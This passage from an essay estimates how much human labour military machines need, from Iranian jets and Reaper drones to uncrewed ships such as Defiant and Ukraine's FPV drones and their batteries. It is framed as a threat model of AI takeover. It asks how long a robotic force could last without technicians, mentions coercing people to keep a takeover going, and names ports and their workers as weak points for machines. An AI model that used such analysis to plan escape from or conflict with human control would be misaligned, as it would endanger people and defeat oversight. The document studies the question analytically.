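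Iran and the Taliban kept aircraft flying for years because they still had people who could repair them, so neither case shows that a fleet can last that long without such people. In 1984 Iran's air force had about 50,000 personnel and 70 operational fighters, or some 700 people per fighter, though many of them worked on transports, radars and air defense. A robotic force that could not swap its own parts would last closer to the 35 days in the first calculation, or 277 days if its machines ran for only an hour a day. One that could swap parts but not make or obtain new ones might last for months or years, depending on its use and its least reliable part.

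Cotra suggests that a small group of coerced people might keep a takeover going. In Iran, holding specialists against their will helped the country keep scarce skills but did not guarantee good work. Ground crews sabotaged fighters, causing an F-5 to crash in 1982 and forcing several F-14s to make emergency landings. The CIA blamed much of the sabotage on a long rivalry between technicians and pilots, not on forced service. Some pilots worried so much about their aircraft that they tried to get out of flying on medical grounds.

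## Uncrewed aircraft and ships and the people who maintain them

Uncrewed aircraft and ships are closer to a robotic force than the Afghan or Iranian fleets were, but nearly all of them also depend on human technicians. Having nobody aboard a machine doesn't mean that nobody controls or maintains it. Pilots on the ground fly the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that watches the ground and fires missiles. The US Navy's *Seahawk*, an uncrewed ship, can steer itself for parts of a voyage with nobody controlling it, but people maintain both it and the Reaper. Satellites are the main military machines that work for years without anyone touching them, and even they receive commands and new software from the ground.

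### The people behind a Reaper patrol

The Air Force counts Reaper operations in patrols. A patrol keeps one aircraft over an area day and night, which takes several aircraft because each must return for fuel and maintenance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* puts the staff for one patrol at about 170 people, whether it uses Reapers or their smaller predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator. A patrol by the larger Global Hawk took about 260 people, some 160 of them image analysts. These figures date from before the Air Force retired the Predator in 2018, so current numbers may differ.

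The table shows the main jobs in one patrol, based on The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015). The last column is a rough judgment, not part of the Guardian's data.

| Work | People | What software could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Flying and operating sensors from a distant control center | 10 pilots, 10 sensor operators | Nearly all of it |
| Takeoff and landing, from near the runway | 4 pilots, 4 sensor operators | All of it |
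| Analyzing video and signals | 42 | Much of it |
| Maintaining four aircraft | 55 | Little, without robots that can make repairs |

Most of the others are commanders, mission coordinators and people who seem to maintain the control and analysis equipment.

Software has already taken over some of this work. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*, the aircraft can now take off and land automatically, and one operator can control up to three of them. If software also did the rest of the flying, analysis and command, each patrol would still need its 55 aircraft maintainers at the airfield, along with people to bring fuel and load missiles. In 2016 the Air Force flew 60 Predator and Reaper patrols a day, according to its 432nd Wing. At 55 maintainers per patrol, those patrols would still have needed about 3,300 maintainers if software had done everything else.

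Reaper maintainers support far more flying per person than fighter mechanics do. A Reaper patrol flies at least 8,760 hours a year and needs about six maintainers per 1,000 flight hours. An F-35A squadron with 288 maintainers and 24 jets flying 200 hours a year each has 60 per 1,000. The number of maintainers per aircraft is similar, about 14 for the Reaper and 12 for the F-35A, so most of the difference comes from how much each aircraft flies. Because nobody is aboard the Reaper, its pilots can change shifts while it stays in the air. It is also a slow, propeller-driven aircraft without stealth coatings, and its long flights mean fewer takeoffs and landings.

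Drones like the Reaper have also had high readiness rates. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Final Predator enters Fleet* reports that when the Air Force received its last Predator, an officer said the fleet had kept a mission capable rate above 90%. The magazine's *The Ups and Downs of MC Rates* reports that in early fiscal 2009 the rate was 84% for all reconnaissance aircraft, 72% for fighters and 58% for bombers. The reconnaissance figure includes crewed aircraft, some of which have also had high rates, so simpler designs and steady support may explain more of the gap than the absence of a pilot.

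Enemy fire shrank the Reaper fleet despite its high mission capable rate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper* reports that the Air Force had 182 Reapers at the end of fiscal 2025 and about 135 some months later, after anti-aircraft fire and drone strikes on bases destroyed or crippled many of the aircraft. An Air Force official told Congress that the smaller fleet had still met every combat requirement.

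### Jet drones that wait on the ground

The US Air Force hopes to maintain its newest drones with far fewer people, partly by hardly flying them in peacetime. These drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, are jets that will accompany crewed fighters. They can fly partly on their own, and Air Force and industry leaders say that one fighter pilot can manage up to six. The first two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A.

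In 2025 the Air Force announced a unit to keep these drones ready to deploy, probably at Beale Air Force Base in California. Fighter squadrons fly often in peacetime because their pilots need practice. Software flies these drones, so the new unit will fly them as little as possible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New CCA Unit at Beale Won’t Be ‘Schoolhouse’ to Teach Pilots*. A spokesperson said the unit would need "an order of magnitude" fewer people than a traditional fighter or drone unit.

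Less flying would not cut maintenance tenfold by itself. The jet in the earlier example needs 300 hours of calendar-based inspections a year and three hours of work per flight hour, so cutting its flying from 200 hours a year to 20 would reduce the work only from 900 hours to 360. Even if the jet never flew, it would need 300 hours, a third of the original amount. To come close to a tenfold reduction, the Air Force must also cut the inspections, for example with simpler aircraft or dry storage that slows corrosion. The spokesperson said the design does simplify maintenance. Part of the saving would also come from doing without most of the pilots and other operators in a traditional unit.

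Faults in parked aircraft can go unnoticed. Seals dry out, batteries age and moisture gets into connectors. If 1% of parked drones develop a hidden fault each month and mechanics test each drone once a year, about 11% of those due for a test will have a fault. Monthly tests would keep that share near 1%, but mechanics would have to do twelve times as many tests.

In a war the drones would fly much more. Major General Joseph Kunkel, an Air Force planner, acknowledged that they must run for hundreds of hours without significant maintenance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Study*. A drone that flew four hours a day would reach 200 hours after 50 days, slightly longer than Operation Epic Fury lasted. Ground crews would still need to refuel, rearm and inspect it between flights. Kunkel also wanted the different types of drone to share many components, which would make parts shortages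 less likely.

The aircraft are further along than the plan for supporting them. Scanlon (2026) reported the first production contracts in June, in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*. The first YFQ-44A left Anduril's Ohio factory in July (Stassis, 2026, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*). By December 1, a YFQ-42A had fired an air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay at a simulated target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

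In October, however, Linda Hurry, the general in charge of Air Force sustainment, said "we're just starting to develop the sustainment framework" for the drones (Harper 2026, *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones*). The service plans to field 500 of them by 2032. Its depots and supply organization are already about 2,600 people short, and it lacks $14 billion for spare parts. The promised savings are still a forecast because the Air Force has not yet published a mission capable rate or a figure for maintenance labor for the drones.

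### Why ships carry engineers

Mechanics can work on a drone once it lands, usually within a day or so. A ship may be at sea for months, so its engineers do much of their work during the voyage.

A diesel engine gradually dirties its oil and clogs its filters. Crews commonly change both after several hundred hours of running, which a ship operating day and night reaches within weeks. Water collects in fuel tanks, and microbes can grow in it and form a sludge that blocks filters and injectors. Many marine engines use seawater for cooling, and the pumps can draw in weed, jellyfish or plastic that blocks the intake strainer. An engineer might clear the strainer in minutes, but if nobody does, the engine overheats or shuts down.

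Salt air corrodes a ship's electrical contacts, and barnacles and algae grow on its hull and propeller. This growth, called fouling, slows the ship, increases its fuel use and can narrow the pipes that carry cooling water. Fouling is usually worst on a ship that sits still in warm water, so a robotic navy could not preserve its ships just by leaving them at anchor.

Designers can avoid some of this work by fitting larger filters, extra pumps and remotely operated valves. They can also install spare engines or generators, but without repairs these help much more on short voyages than on long ones. Suppose a ship runs four generators but needs only two, and each runs for an average of one year before it fails.

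| Time at sea without repair | Chance that one particular generator still works | Chance that at least two of four still work |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 92% | 99.8% |
| 90 days | 78% | 97% |
| One year | 37% | 47% |

The ship could instead run two generators and switch on the other two only when needed. If the idle ones did not age, its chance of still having two working generators after a year would rise from 47% to 68%. This calculation assumes that the generators fail independently, but one tank of dirty fuel could stop all four.

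### Thirty days without a mechanic

Before the Navy could begin developing large uncrewed ships, Congress required it to show that engines could run unattended for 720 hours, or 30 days. Six industry teams had done this by 2024, according to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024). The rules allowed no human intervention or maintenance, even preventive.

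A single success is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an engine that averages only 720 hours between failures would still pass 37% of the time. Six successes are much better evidence that large marine diesels can last a month, unless the teams left out failed attempts. The last test was run in Utah, far from waves and salt air. It took place between June 19 and September 5, a period long enough to include preparation or earlier attempts.

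Engine makers are aiming for longer periods. The Maritime Executive's *Everllence’s 175D Engine Capable of 1,500 Hours of Unmanned Operation* (2026) reports that Everllence announced in November 2026 that a prototype project would use one of its engines for up to 1,500 hours, or about two months, of uncrewed operation. This figure is the manufacturer's claim about the engine's capability and was not measured on a voyage.

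### Defiant

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has gone furthest toward a ship that needs no engineers at sea. Its No Manning Required Ship program, or NOMARS, produced the USX-1 *Defiant*, a 180-foot ship with no provision for people aboard, so the design can leave out bunks, a galley and passageways and use the space for machinery or fuel. DARPA says that without people aboard to maintain the ship's systems, reliability "becomes the new hardest problem." The target is up to a year at sea without human intervention, according to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*.

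*Defiant* still relies on people in port. DARPA simplified the hull so that almost any port, or a small yard that normally services yachts and tugs, can maintain it. If the ship's equipment comes in modules, workers can replace a failed unit and repair it later ashore, much as squadrons do with aircraft components. In one planned test, *Defiant* would carry four 200-kilowatt generators from the company Hyliion. Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform for KARNO Core* (2026) explains that a designer could spread such units around a ship, so that losing one would not cut off all power.

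Refueling *Defiant* also takes people on the supplying ship. In September 2025, with nobody aboard, *Defiant* took on water in place of fuel through a probe from another ship. DARPA based the method on normal Navy refueling so that supply ship crews would find it familiar.

The sea trials have so far been short compared with the target of a year at sea. In September 2025 *Defiant* sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington state to Port Hueneme, California, in five days. After a week of tests that included docking by itself, it sailed another 1,000 nautical miles and reached Long Beach at the end of the month. At the first trip's average speed of about nine knots, a ship would cover some 80,000 nautical miles in a year, and the two trips together come to less than 3% of that.

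Engineers then spent the winter making changes to improve reliability. The ship returned to the water in February 2026, and in March DARPA was testing improved navigation and machinery software. In November the boat company Arc said it would supply a new electrical system that can find faults and restore power by itself, according to MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026). People ashore will be able to start the high-voltage equipment, a job that once required a technician. The announcement gives the ship's endurance as up to 90 days, a quarter of DARPA's target.

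Even if *Defiant* lasted a year, a fleet of such ships would still need human technicians, though fewer of them, at predictable times and in a limited number of ports. In a conflict between people and machines, those ports and their workers would be an obvious weak point for the machines, unless robots could do the repairs.

### The Navy's other uncrewed ships

In 2023 four uncrewed Navy ships crossed the Pacific with a task group and reached Sydney. Before they left, a team from Leidos, the company behind their autonomy software, loaded hundreds of spare parts onto two of them, *Ranger* and *Mariner*, according to Seapower's *U.S. Navy deployment puts Leidos autonomy on display* (2023). Leidos described the ships' reliability as remarkably high, but an executive at one of its subsidiaries said that the record did not necessarily cover rough open seas. Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with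 Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026) reports that in October 2026 *Seahawk*, which had also made the crossing, became the first uncrewed ship to deploy with an American carrier strike group. Someone has to come aboard an uncrewed ship to fit spare parts, and the crewed ships around *Seahawk* could presumably send people to help with repairs.

Official reviews contain little about how much labor such ships need. GAO examined the Navy's plan to buy 21 uncrewed vessels for $4.3 billion over five years and found that the estimate left out the data storage and software they would need, according to HSToday. GAO recommended that the Navy estimate the full cost of developing and operating them. Four years later, GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that, after decades of research, the Navy had limited success in turning uncrewed prototypes into regular programs. GAO attributed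 this to turnover among leaders, competition for money with traditional ships and an organization that plans around individual vessels. Its public findings do not address whether breakdowns or support costs also held the programs back.

The Navy is nevertheless buying more. In September 2026 it announced plans to order 30 medium-sized uncrewed ships, ten from each of three companies (Trevithick, 2026, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*). Designs from seven companies are in sea trials that should end in December. They must be able to travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderate waves, a trip of just over four days, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026).

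| Ship or engine | Time without people aboard or maintenance | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Medium uncrewed ships | About 4 days | Navy requirement; trials under way |
| *Defiant*, first open-ocean trip | 5 days | Completed in September 2025 |
| Six engine systems | 30 days | Completed by 2024 |
| Everllence engine | About 62 days | Manufacturer's figure |
| *Defiant* | 90 days | Figure in a supplier's announcement |
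| *Defiant* | Up to a year | DARPA's target |

### Machines that nobody can reach

Engineers can build machines that run for years without anyone touching them, and have done so for space and the seabed. NASA launched its two Voyager probes in 1977, and both were still sending data more than 45 years later. The rover Opportunity, which NASA planned to use on Mars for about three months, worked for more than 14 years. Engineers typically design the amplifiers in seabed telecommunications cables to last 25 years.

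Even a machine that no one can reach can receive some maintenance. After a memory chip failed on Voyager 1, engineers on Earth restored usable data in 2024 by moving software to other parts of the spacecraft's memory. An AI system could probably do this kind of repair without human help, since the work requires only a radio link, but it could not have replaced the chip.

Building a machine to last a long time without repair is expensive. Engineers choose parts with long records of reliability, test them for months and run them well below their limits. They also duplicate vital equipment. Curiosity, a Mars rover of about 900 kilograms, cost roughly $2.5 billion. A mass-produced military robot built to last would cost far less, but still more than one built to last a month. The duplicate equipment would also add weight, leaving less capacity for fuel, weapons or armor.

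These machines also have easier work than most military vehicles. A cable amplifier has no moving parts and sits in cold water at a nearly constant temperature. Opportunity drove only about 45 kilometers in total, which a truck can cover in an hour, and its controllers could spend days planning a difficult stretch. An army's vehicles carry changing loads through mud, dust and salt, often as fast as the fighting requires. A parked sensor or a slow patrol ship has more in common with a space probe than a tank does.

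Reliability also doesn't protect equipment from outside damage, whether accidental or deliberately caused by an enemy. Fishing gear and anchors cause most of the 150 to 200 faults in telecommunications cables each year, and the owners send crewed ships to repair them.

Durability is worth less when the enemy is likely to destroy a machine soon. Suppose a machine breaks down after 60 days on average, and the enemy destroys such machines after 60 days on average. If both happen at random, the machine gives an average of 30 days' service. A version that ran for an average of a year before breaking down would be six times as reliable but give about 52 days' service, only about 70% more. If it cost twice as much, the force would get more service from two of the cheaper machines. This is one reason armies treat many small drones as expendable.

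## Small drones: repair, replacement and batteries

A pilot flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching video from its camera. The drone usually carries an explosive and blows up on its target, so its owner replaces it instead of maintaining it. Ukraine fights Russia with millions of these drones, so the war shows how much human work remains when nobody has to repair a machine after it flies.

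### From thousands of drones to millions

Ukraine made about 3,000 to 5,000 FPV drones in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security. By January 2026 more than 160 companies were making them and could make over 8 million a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). But the state procurement agency supplied only 2.4 million FPV drones to the military in 2025, and an online ordering system delivered another 200,000 drones, the Kyiv Independent reports.

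Ukraine's output of all types of drones has roughly doubled or more each year. It rose from 800,000 in 2023 to 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025 (Euromaidan Press, 2026, *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*). In April 2026 the Defense Ministry was aiming for more than 7 million that year (Wall, 2026, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*). By July, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was producing 10 million a year, or about 27,000 a day, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

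Front-line units have still wanted more drones. In October 2025 a brigade was using several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500, according to *Game of drones*, a Polish research institute's study by Nieczypor and Matuszak.

Units wait for replacement drones just as they wait for repairs. Ukrainian units can now order from an online store with 1,800 items, and those in stock arrive in about eight days, according to Mukhina (2026), in *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine’s unique 1,800-item weapons store?* With an eight-day wait, a brigade that used 2,500 drones a month, or 83 a day, would have about 670 on order at any time.

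When small drones are replaced rather than repaired, much of the work moves to factories. A reusable drone with four motors can fly 20 sorties on the same motors if none fails, but 20 single-use drones need 80. The Ukrainian company TAF Industries makes about 80,000 drones a month. *Powering the Modern Battlefield* (2026), by the battery market research firm Benchmark, estimates that this output uses about 20 million battery cells and 50 million magnets a year. Ukraine's target of 400,000 FPV drones a month would require 1.6 million motors. The Ukrainian company Motor-G was approaching 100,000 motors a month in 2025, according to *Building the Arsenal*, a study by the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defense research group.

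### Preparing a new drone

A new FPV drone is seldom ready for combat when it leaves the factory. In June 2026 ArmyInform, a Ukrainian military news outlet, described a marine battalion's workshop where almost every drone arrives fully assembled but still needs changes. One technician assembles and solders, another looks after ground equipment and the repeaters that relay radio signals, and a third loads firmware and tests the drones. The firmware includes settings for how strongly the motors respond when the drone tilts, and a drone with unsuitable settings flies badly even if every part works.

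*From repair to innovation*, an article about another front-line workshop, reports that technicians spend up to five minutes testing the video, controls and motors. They then take 15 to 30 minutes to change radio frequencies and settings, solder in the board that sets off the explosive, move the antenna if necessary and fit propellers. Drones from an unfamiliar maker also need a test flight in a field, and a team can test 15 to 20 in half a day. Batteries usually come separately, according to Zaichyky's *About the drone workshop that helps to destroy the russians*, so someone must also charge and fit them.

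These times add up to 20 to 35 minutes of work for a drone that may fly for 15 minutes at most. Even if nobody ever repairs the drone, that is 1.3 to 2.3 hours of labor per flight hour, between a quarter and half of the F-35A's 4.79. The comparison is rough because the drone's figure covers only preparation, while the fighter's includes repairs.

A brigade that needed 2,500 drones a month would spend about 830 to 1,460 hours a month preparing them. People in the second workshop work 12 to 14 hours a day, so two to four of them could do this work. But a workshop for a drone battalion typically has ten to 12 soldiers, according to the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy. These soldiers also repair drones, print parts, assemble and test battery packs, and adapt explosives.

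Factory faults used to add more to the repair workload. *From repair to innovation* describes drones that kept crashing because of a fault in their video equipment. An engineer fixed it in an hour, whereas sending the drones back to the manufacturer would have taken two days each way. A technician told ArmyInform that serious factory faults were rare by June 2026. The bigger problem was the number of models, each with its own parts and settings. Ukraine's drone forces had more than 250 models in October 2025, and the technician wanted to choose a few of the best and make many more of those.

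### One workshop's success rate

CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reports that Andriy Khoma, the commander of one Ukrainian unit, said about 30% of its FPV missions were effective before it set up a workshop and 70% afterward. If each drone costs $350, the middle of the $300 to $400 range that Just Security gives, the cost of one successful mission would fall from about $1,170 to $500, which would easily justify half an hour of preparation.

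The evidence is weak, however, because it is one commander's estimate, with no dates, number of sorties or definition of success. Another version of the article, from USCC, the Ukrainian research center its author heads, describes the figure as the success rate of FPV sorties, which is no more precise. Success might mean reaching the target rather than destroying it, and Nieczypor and Matuszak estimate that 60% to 80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target.

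Other changes could also explain the improvement. Nieczypor and Matuszak report that the overall accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30% in 2022 to 70% two years later, so Khoma's unit may have improved no more than the rest. An analyst in a National Guard drone unit told C4ISRNET that the best FPV pilots succeed on 70% to 80% of missions, average ones on 40% to 50%, and new ones sometimes on only 20%. A unit's success rate could therefore rise from 30% to 70% just because its pilots gained experience.

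A workshop very probably helps, because a pilot with a broken camera or a jammed radio can hit few targets. According to USCC, crews without a workshop must do the technical work themselves, which leaves them less ready to fight. But Khoma's figures cannot show how much of the 40-point gain came from the workshop.

### Drones that expire in storage

A drone can become useless in storage even if no part fails. Most FPV pilots control their drones and receive video by radio. If the enemy jams a drone's video frequency, the pilot can no longer see where it is going. In 2023 a frequency stayed usable for about six months, but it now lasts three months or less in some areas, according to TechRadar's *'The second life of drones'*. The Ukrainian state orders drones in batches of 10,000 to 20,000, and conditions at the front often change before the drones arrive.

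Halving the time a radio frequency remains usable can waste far more than half of a batch of drones. Suppose a batch of 20,000 takes two months to arrive, and units then use 5,000 a month. If the frequency works for six months from the date of the order, units have four months to fly all 20,000. If it works for only three months, they have one month and can fly just 5,000. The other 15,000 have good motors and frames but need new radios.

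ReDrone, a workshop set up by a Ukrainian charity, the Sternenko Community Foundation, refurbishes up to 2,000 drones a month, mainly by replacing their video transmitters with ones that use frequencies the enemy jams less. It also strips drones with poor frames or defective fiber-optic coils for parts. The project grew out of barter between units, some of which offered hundreds of outdated drones in exchange for scarce transmitters. Sternenko Community's *ReDrone* explains that units often lack the time and resources to modify drones themselves.

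At 2,000 a month, ReDrone would need seven and a half months to refit the 15,000 drones in the example. Some of the new transmitters would also become outdated unless units used each drone soon after its refit. The workshop could refit at most 24,000 drones a year, about 1% of the 2.6 million delivered in 2025. Units do much of this work themselves. Their workshops replace transmitters and adapt to Russian jamming every week, according to Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues, who interviewed manufacturers and military workshops in late 2025.

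Obsolescence is a maintenance problem because it is fixed in the same way as a broken part, by opening the drone, replacing a component and testing the result. New software can help only if the transmitter and antenna can work on another frequency. A drone that could find and attack its target without a radio link would avoid the problem, though the enemy might counter it with decoys, nets or interceptors.

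Drones that trail a fiber-optic cable also avoid jamming, but they have other drawbacks. Shellfire, wind and other drones can cut the cable. The analyst who spoke to C4ISRNET put the success rate of fiber-optic drones at 40% to 50% at best. The cable and its spool add weight. TAF's largest fiber-optic model has a battery about a third bigger than that of its largest radio model, but its warhead weighs three kilograms instead of five.

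### When repair is worth it

Many small drones return after each flight and can be reused, including reconnaissance quadcopters such as the Chinese-made Mavic and bombers that drop explosives. Heavy bombers such as the Vampire can carry larger loads. The workshop described in *From repair to innovation* sends heavy bombers back to the manufacturer when they develop serious faults.

Repairing a reusable drone, like making it more durable, is worth less if the enemy is likely to destroy it soon. If the enemy brings it down on one sortie in 20 and it breaks down on one in 50, it will fly about 14 sorties on average without repair and 20 with repair. If the enemy brings it down on every second sortie, repair raises the average only from 1.96 to 2. Losses can be very high. Ukraine brought down 24,000 Russian copter drones in August 2026, or about 770 a day, according to *Ukraine downed a record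 24,000 Russian copter drones in August* (Vivdych, 2026).

A Mavic 3 cost about $2,900 in mid-2022, according to the Snake Island Institute. It would have to fly more than eight sorties to cost less per sortie than a $350 FPV drone. This comparison ignores batteries and explosives. The two drones also do different jobs, since one Mavic can watch a road for half an hour and guide several attacks.

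Even a cheap FPV drone can be worth repairing. The volunteers at Zaichyky usually take 30 minutes to an hour to repair one. If an hour of labor and a new part cost $50 in total, repair saves about $300. Usually, though, the drone has exploded or lies where its owner can't reach it. The other side can sometimes recover the drones that are out of their owners' reach. A Russian workshop in occupied Donetsk builds FPV drones out of captured and damaged Ukrainian ones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russians turn captured Ukrainian drones into 'Frankenstein' weapons and send them back* (2026).

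Repair also becomes more valuable when replacements run short, whatever their price, because a unit that cannot buy another drone has good reason to spend a day fixing the one it has. In 2025, Chinese export restrictions left Ukrainian forces struggling to get enough Mavics, according to RBC-Ukraine's *China halts Mavic drone sales*.

### What a battery allows

Batteries limit most small drones to short flights. Benchmark describes the battery pack in one TAF drone with a ten-inch frame. The pack has 24 cells, wired six in series to raise the voltage and four in parallel to raise the current, and holds about 444 watt-hours (Wh). Benchmark estimates that the cells store 250 to 270 Wh per kilogram. The casing and wiring lower this to 200 to 230 Wh per kilogram for the whole pack, which weighs about two kilograms.

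Burning a kilogram of gasoline releases around 12,000 Wh of heat. A small engine that turned only a fifth of that into useful work would still get about 11 times as much work from each kilogram as a motor gets from the battery pack. This is one reason many long-range drones have engines.

Flight time is usable energy divided by power:

flight time = usable battery energy / average power

TAF's largest radio-controlled FPV drone has a battery pack of about 660 Wh and can fly for up to 15 minutes with a five-kilogram warhead. If it used the whole charge in that time, it would draw an average of 2,640 watts.

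Adding batteries extends a drone's hover time less than proportionally, because the drone also gets heavier. If the propellers stay the same, the power needed to hover rises with weight raised to an exponent of 1.5. For example, adding a second two-kilogram pack to a drone that weighs six kilograms with its first doubles its energy but raises its weight to eight kilograms. The drone then needs 54% more power, so it can hover only about 30% longer.

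Better battery cells store more energy for the same weight. The Ukrainian company Pawell increased one reusable drone's range from about 135 kilometers to 197 by changing its battery cells, according to *200 kilometres into enemy rear areas*. The drone struck an ammunition depot and returned with a tenth of its charge left.

**Cold.** Low temperatures raise a battery's internal resistance, so its voltage drops further when the motors draw a large current. If a 22.2-volt pack with a resistance of 0.02 ohms supplies 70 amps, it loses 1.4 volts. If the cold triples the resistance, it loses 4.2 volts and delivers 18 volts, which is normal only for a nearly empty pack. The drone may have to land or may crash with much of its energy unused. The Snake Island Institute reports that in 2022 some cells in Ukrainian drones lost charge rapidly in winter and that sudden voltage drops cut sorties short.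 Crews can keep packs warm until takeoff.

A lithium-ion pack typically takes one to three hours to charge. Faster charging heats and wears the cells. Charging them below freezing can coat one electrode with lithium metal, which permanently reduces capacity and can cause a short circuit. Batteries therefore need a warm place to charge as well as a power supply. Frolova's *Ukraine Deploys First Mobile Drone Repair Workshops to Frontlines* reports that Ukraine's Nebokray mobile workshops have heating and that the fully equipped version has a charging station.

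A lithium-ion pack can usually take several hundred full charges before it loses a fifth of its capacity, though draining it in 15 minutes wears it out faster. Finished Ukrainian packs cost $90 to $130. A single-use drone destroys its pack on the first flight, so each sortie bears the full price. If a $110 pack lasts 300 flights on a reusable drone, it costs about 37 cents per flight, plus a little for electricity.

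A crushed, punctured or overcharged battery cell can overheat, release flammable gas and set off the cells around it. Water can cool a burning pack, but the fire may restart later. A hard landing can damage a pack with little visible sign, so crews should inspect it before recharging it. They also need to keep packs well away from one another and from explosives during charging.

### One day's batteries

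The following calculation is for a hypothetical unit that each day flies 80 FPV sorties, close to the 2,500 a month that a brigade needs, along with 120 reconnaissance flights and ten heavy bomber flights. It assumes that every battery pack starts empty and every flight uses a full charge. The energy figures for the two reusable types, reconnaissance drones and heavy bombers, are assumed round numbers.

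| Drone | Sorties a day | Energy per sortie | Energy a day | Battery packs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use FPV | 80 | 444 Wh | 35.5 kWh | 80 destroyed |
| Reusable reconnaissance | 120 | 80 Wh | 9.6 kWh | 20 in rotation |
| Reusable heavy bomber | 10 | 2,000 Wh | 20 kWh | 5 in rotation |
| Total | 210 | | 65.1 kWh | |

The number of packs in rotation follows the same rule as the number of parts in a repair pipeline. The reconnaissance drones use five packs an hour. If each pack takes four hours to fly, cool, charge and return to the crew, 20 are in rotation. The bombers fly once an hour for ten hours of the night, and their larger packs take five hours to complete the same cycle, so the bombers need five packs. A unit would also want some spares. If the reconnaissance packs had to go to a charging station in the rear and took 24 hours to return, the unit would need 120 instead of 20.

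If 85% of the electricity ends up as usable charge, the generator must supply about 77 kilowatt-hours a day. At 2.5 kilowatt-hours per liter of fuel, it would burn about 31 liters a day, which one person could bring in two cans. A small generator commonly needs an oil change about every 100 hours, or every four days if it runs day and night.

Supplying battery packs is harder than supplying fuel. The FPV drones destroy 80 of their own battery packs a day, which contain 1,920 cells, weigh 160 kilograms and cost about $8,800 at $110 a pack. The packs destroyed in a month weigh nearly five tons. The reconnaissance drones fly more often but wear out only 12 packs a month, if each pack lasts 300 flights.

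If cold weather shortens flights by a quarter, the reconnaissance drones need 160 flights a day to watch the same area for the same time. The unit then needs about 27 packs in rotation and must change batteries 40 more times a day.

### Where the cells come from

The world has far more battery-making capacity than drones need. Benchmark estimates that military drones worldwide used about 1.7 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2025. Global capacity for making lithium batteries was about 3,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, according to *Wanted*, an article from the British defense research institute RUSI. A single production line in an electric-car battery factory can make eight gigawatt-hours a year, almost five times what those drones used.

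China has about 80% of the world's capacity to make lithium-ion cells and supplies an estimated 85% of the active material for cathodes and more than 90% for anodes, according to RUSI's *The Battery Gap* (2026). Ukraine's imports of lithium-ion cells and packs rose from 6 million in 2021 to 56 million in 2024, though these figures may include batteries for uses other than drones.

At least seven Ukrainian companies assemble drone battery packs. Savchii and colleagues found that the cells usually come from China, and less often from South Korea or Taiwan. Everything else in the pack, such as cables and fasteners, makes up only about 20% of its cost. Pawell, which uses mostly Samsung cells, plans to make 10,000 batteries a day, according to *Lviv engineers bring technologies from Asia to Ukraine to produce 10,000 batteries*. That is more than a third of Zelensky's figure of 27,000 drones a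 day, but this production would not reduce the number of cells Ukraine must import.

In March, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine advances drone production without Chinese components* (2026), citing The New York Times, reported that Ukraine could make drones without parts imported from China. In June, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's arms makers reveal the defense sector's most critical shortage* (2026) put the Chinese share of components at up to 40% for some companies. Both reports can be true, because a country that can build some drones without Chinese parts may not be able to build millions that way. Even a battery with no Chinese cells may depend on Chinese factories, because South Korean and Japanese cell makers also buy materials from China.

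Russia has much the same weakness. The Insider describes a Russian battery project that imports its materials and equipment from China and assembles them in Russia. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* concludes that every drone in the war depends on China in some way.

In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio, which cut the company off from its battery supplier. Skydio then rationed customers to one battery per drone, according to Benchmark. If a drone flies for half an hour and its only battery takes an hour and a half to charge, it can be in the air at most a quarter of the time, even if nothing breaks. In October 2025 China announced export controls that cover advanced batteries, then suspended them until November 10, 2026. The controls apply to cells that store at least 300 Wh per kilogram, slightly more than Benchmark's estimate for the cells in TAF's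 drone.

Other countries would need years to replace Chinese battery suppliers. According to RUSI, only 70% to 85% of the cells made by new manufacturers are typically usable for the first several years, compared with well over 90% at the leading companies. Production in Europe and the United States costs up to 50% more than in China before subsidies. An army may accept the higher price, but paying more during a war cannot replace years of manufacturing experience.

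### Whether disposability removes the technician

When a drone is used only once, nobody has to check it for cracks after a flight, replace worn bearings or record its flight hours. Much of the other work moves back to factories or forward to workshops near the front. Russian artillery and drones can reach the technicians there, so some workshops now move around. The Modern War Institute reports that a Lithuanian paramilitary organization has developed a workshop in a vehicle for about $36,000, where two technicians can work for up to two days without outside power.

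Moving work to a factory could still help a force that had few people or none. Repeating the same steps on thousands of identical drones is usually easier to automate than finding a different fault in each damaged one. Preparation at the front would also be easier to automate if the force had three models instead of 250 and could fit the right radios at the factory. But as long as enemy jamming makes a new radio useless in three months, someone has to keep changing the design or the drones already in storage.

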